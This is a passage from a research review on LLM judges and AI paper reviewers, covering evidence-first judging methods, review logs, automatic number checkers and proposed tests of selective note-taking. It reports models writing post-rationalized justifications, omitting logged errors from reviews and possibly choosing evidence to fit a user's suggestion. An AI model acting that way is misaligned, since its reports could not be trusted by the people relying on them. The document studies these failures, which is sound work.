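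The researchers compared this with a plain judge, which gave a verdict and a short explanation, and a structured judge, which also had to consider the four criteria. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each judged 1,000 pairs. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people compared 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

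The researchers then added three sets of labels to the summaries. The "true" labels attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to an older type of program, the false labels swapped these, and the third set was meaningless. In the paraphrased pairs, even the "true" labels were wrong about the second summary. The table shows how often one of the judges, Gemma-2-9B, preferred the first summary, preferred the second or called a tie.

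| Labels | Plain judge | Structured judge | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 / 460 / 0 | 97 / 63 / 840 | 34 / 29 / 937 |
| True | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| False | 800 / 200 / 0 | 683 / 107 / 210 | 39 / 38 / 923 |
| Meaningless | 960 / 40 / 0 | 540 / 220 / 240 | 39 / 33 / 928 |

Labels barely affected Proof-Before-Preference in any of the five models. In another test, the researchers showed false labels, then revealed the true ones after the verdict. The plain judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, the structured judges 76% to 82%, and Proof-Before-Preference 5% to 22%.

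It is less clear why the labels affected the other judges. Gemma still preferred the first summary when the labels were swapped, so it wasn't simply favouring the summary labelled as a language model's. Mistral-7B, as a plain judge, chose the first summary in every pair under both true and false labels, yet changed 76% of its verdicts after the late reveal. It may have been reacting to being corrected.

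The experiment's biggest weakness is that Proof-Before-Preference nearly always called a tie. That was usually the right answer, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also pass all of these tests, so we don't know whether the method can still recognise a better summary. The labels also stayed visible while the model wrote its notes. Hiding them would be simpler where possible.

Listing criteria without requiring notes may even make a judge easier to mislead. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the structured judges shifted towards it by 9 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 for the plain judges and at most 2 for Proof-Before-Preference. A judge told to reward completeness may score padding as completeness. But the printed prompt for the structured judge asks for the verdict before the explanation, so this result doesn't show that reasoning through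 the criteria first would have the same effect.

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) found that a stricter version of this method made judgements worse. Two commercial reasoning models judged 500 comparisons from each of three datasets. In one set-up, the model saved a record of the evidence, and a separate call reached the verdict from that record alone. These verdicts agreed less often with human preferences and depended more on which answer came first. Asking for the evidence and the verdict in a single response did not have this effect.

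The study can't show which part of the stricter set-up made the results worse, because it added a call, froze the record and removed the original text all at once. Removing the text is a plausible cause, since the judge could no longer recover anything the notes had left out. For now, it seems safer to ask for the evidence first but let the model look back at the source.

### Keeping a log

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to review papers by reading one section at a time and keeping a log of the paper's claims, its own questions and its notes. The model marks each claim as unverified, supported, weak or invalid, and updates the mark as it reads. The software rejects any strength or weakness in the final review that doesn't cite entries in the log.

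One paper claimed to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene in under 10 seconds. The agent logged the claim as unverified at its first step, then looked for the timings and the hardware used to run the method. It found neither, marked the claim invalid at step 23, and listed the missing details as a weakness. ("Weak" would have been fairer, since the claim could still be true.)

Two experts checked 120 points from 30 reviews. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. Some entries gave a number from the wrong row of a table, and others added an explanation that wasn't in the paper. 84.2% of the points passed both checks. Most of the errors were in the log entries themselves, so a reader who checked the points only against the log would miss them.

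Fang and colleagues also tested ProReviewer on 115 papers with planted logical errors, taken from an earlier study. Its reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best competing system, which ran on a far larger model. They then examined 50 cases where ProReviewer's review missed an error in a paper's conclusions. In 44% of them, the agent had recorded the problem in its log but left it out of the review. Keeping the log had helped the agent find these errors, but it was not required to use those findings in the review.

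The citation rule doesn't cover the overall score either. The agent can enter any whole number from 1 to 10, and its training rewarded scores close to the human average. The first stage of training also used examples that were post-rationalizations by design. A larger model received a paper with a human review and score, then wrote the steps a reviewer might have taken to reach them. The agent could therefore have learned to imitate the steps of an investigation without learning to base its score on what it finds. However, it has no human review to work towards when it reviews a new paper, and later training may have changed its habits.

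Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, tested whether an AI reviewer needs to follow its steps in a fixed order. Their reviewer reads the paper, searches the literature, and then assesses novelty, impact, methods and framing. They compared it with a version that had the same tools but received the stages in random order and could choose its own order. That version often skipped important steps or did them out of order, and a judging model rated its reviews lower.

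Vats and colleagues don't say how often the model skipped steps, and the shuffled instructions may have confused it. ProReviewer also chooses what to read next, yet it outperformed systems with more rigid procedures. Its training penalised it for finishing before it had read every main section. Preventing a reviewer from skipping steps may therefore matter more than making it follow a particular order.

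### Checks that run by themselves

The best evidence for enforcing a step comes from an experiment on writing papers. Nguyen and Bagci had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise 24 draft papers, each in response to a review. The drafts contained 138 planted wrong numbers, most of which made the paper's own method look better. The model could also use a number checker. The model writes a few lines of code to calculate each number from the raw data, and the checker runs the code and compares the result with the text. The experiment varied how the check ran.

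| Type of check | Errors left per paper | Errors corrected | Turns the writing model took per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 61 | 7.1 |
| Optional tool, described in the prompt | 2.96 | 67 | 6.6 |
| No check, but random refusals of edits | 2.71 | 73 | 16.5 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 at the end | 0.12 | 135 | 14.0 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0.00 | 137 | 8.7 |
| Automatic check that blocks bad edits | 0.00 | 138 | 19.9 |

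The optional tool left about as many errors as no check, while both automatic versions removed every error, although with the automatic message the model deleted one wrong number instead of correcting it. The random refusals show that interrupting the model was not enough by itself. In another test, a note from the "lead author" told the model not to weaken the paper's headline results. With either automatic check, the model still corrected all 96 errors that made the paper's method look better.

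Other models did better when offered the optional tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 errors per paper, and Opus 5.5 left none in its eight papers. Both took five to six times as many turns as Sonnet, and may have made fewer errors because they worked more carefully, not because of the tool. Nguyen and Bagci didn't record whether either model used the tool, and didn't test either without it.

This was also a favourable case for the checker, because every planted error had correct code attached. In a separate sample of numbers that models had written themselves, the checker caught 14 of the 16 errors that people found. It missed the other two because the code calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence.

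The experiment suggests that a reviewer's harness should open the sources and run the checks itself, rather than just offer a search tool or a calculator. Even then, the reviewer's verdict might not depend on the results. A writer who learns that a number is wrong also receives the right value and only has to type it in, while a reviewer has to decide how much the error matters. In Nguyen and Bagci's reviewing experiment, models quoted wrong numbers but barely lowered their scores.

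The reviewers in the writing experiment were no more responsive. New reviews gave the finished papers average scores between 26.1 and 27.5 out of 100 under every type of check, whether or not the errors had been removed. Nguyen and Bagci suggest giving a reviewer the checker's log alongside the paper, but they haven't tested this. A conference could also set a rule in advance, such as sending any paper with several numbers that fail the check to a human editor. The check would then affect what happens to the paper even if it didn't change the model's score.

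### Changing what the reviewer sees

*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes that reviewers of computational research see the results of running the code before they read the authors' account. Authors would submit their code, data and a short list of claims, naming the script meant to support each one. The conference's AI system would run the scripts and write a report on which claims the results support. Authors could correct the code or the list, but could not edit the report.

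In Chen's invented example, authors claim that a new way of scheduling network traffic reduces delays, maintains throughput when data is lost, and works in real 5G networks. The script for the first claim runs successfully, so the report lists that claim as supported for the artificial traffic tested. One of the comparison methods crashes in the second test, so that claim is listed as partly supported. The third claim has no script or data, so it is listed as unsupported. In an ordinary paper, a confident sentence about 5G in the abstract might have influenced the reviewer before they noticed that it had no support.

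Nobody has built this system. It wouldn't suit theoretical or qualitative work, and some experiments cost too much to repeat. Chen also cites benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 in which the best agents scored only about 21% at reproducing research, though agents have improved a great deal since. A more lasting problem is that the reviewer would still begin with a story, now written by the conference's model. To test whether the change helps, Chen proposes planting defects in submissions and comparing reviewers who read the reports with reviewers who read ordinary manuscripts.

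A much easier change is to put the evidence before the claim in the prompt. An ordinary language model can't judge a claim it hasn't reached yet. This order wouldn't stop the model from relying on its memory over the evidence once it reaches the claim, and a search agent needs the claim before it can search. But the change would take almost no effort to test.

### Costs and selective notes

ProReviewer uses about 135,000 tokens per paper, compared with about 20,000 for a system that reads the paper once. With such a small model, this costs less than a cent, but the same increase would cost more with a large one. In the writing experiment, blocking bad edits took more than twice as many turns as sending a message and removed no more errors. REAL avoids these extra steps by training a model to withhold its verdict when evidence is missing, but this requires suitable training data.

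Imposing an order can also make the verdict less accurate. In addition to the result in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, the diffusion model LLaDA became less accurate when Devasier made it complete most of its justification before the verdict. Developers should therefore compare accuracy with and without the imposed order.

The problem is hardest to detect when a model already has a verdict and writes its evidence notes to fit. Locking the notes doesn't prevent this, because the final verdict will follow from a biased selection of evidence. Checking that the quotations are real won't reveal the bias.

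Researchers could test this by keeping the evidence the same and changing the model's starting view. Suppose a source contains three passages that support a claim and three equally strong ones that oppose it. The user says the claim is probably true in some runs, says it is probably false in others, and gives no opinion in the rest. The researchers then count how many passages from each side the model quotes in its notes. If the model favours whichever side the user suggested, and the shift is larger than the variation between runs without a suggestion, it is selecting evidence to fit the suggestion.

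The researchers would also edit the notes, then ask a new copy of the model for a verdict based on the edited versions. Together, the two tests distinguish four cases.

| | Editing the notes changes the verdict | Editing the notes does not change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Notes stay the same whatever the user suggests** | The notes are fair and the verdict uses them | The notes are fair but the verdict ignores them |
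| **Notes follow the user's suggestion** | The verdict rests on a biased selection | The notes are biased and the verdict ignores them |

A model might follow the suggestion only because it tends to agree with users, which wouldn't show how it treats its own beliefs. To test that, researchers could choose claims that the model firmly judges true or false without seeing any sources, and replace the names with meaningless codes in half of the runs, as Zhang and Li did with genes. If the notes are more balanced without the names, the model had been using what it remembered to choose the evidence.
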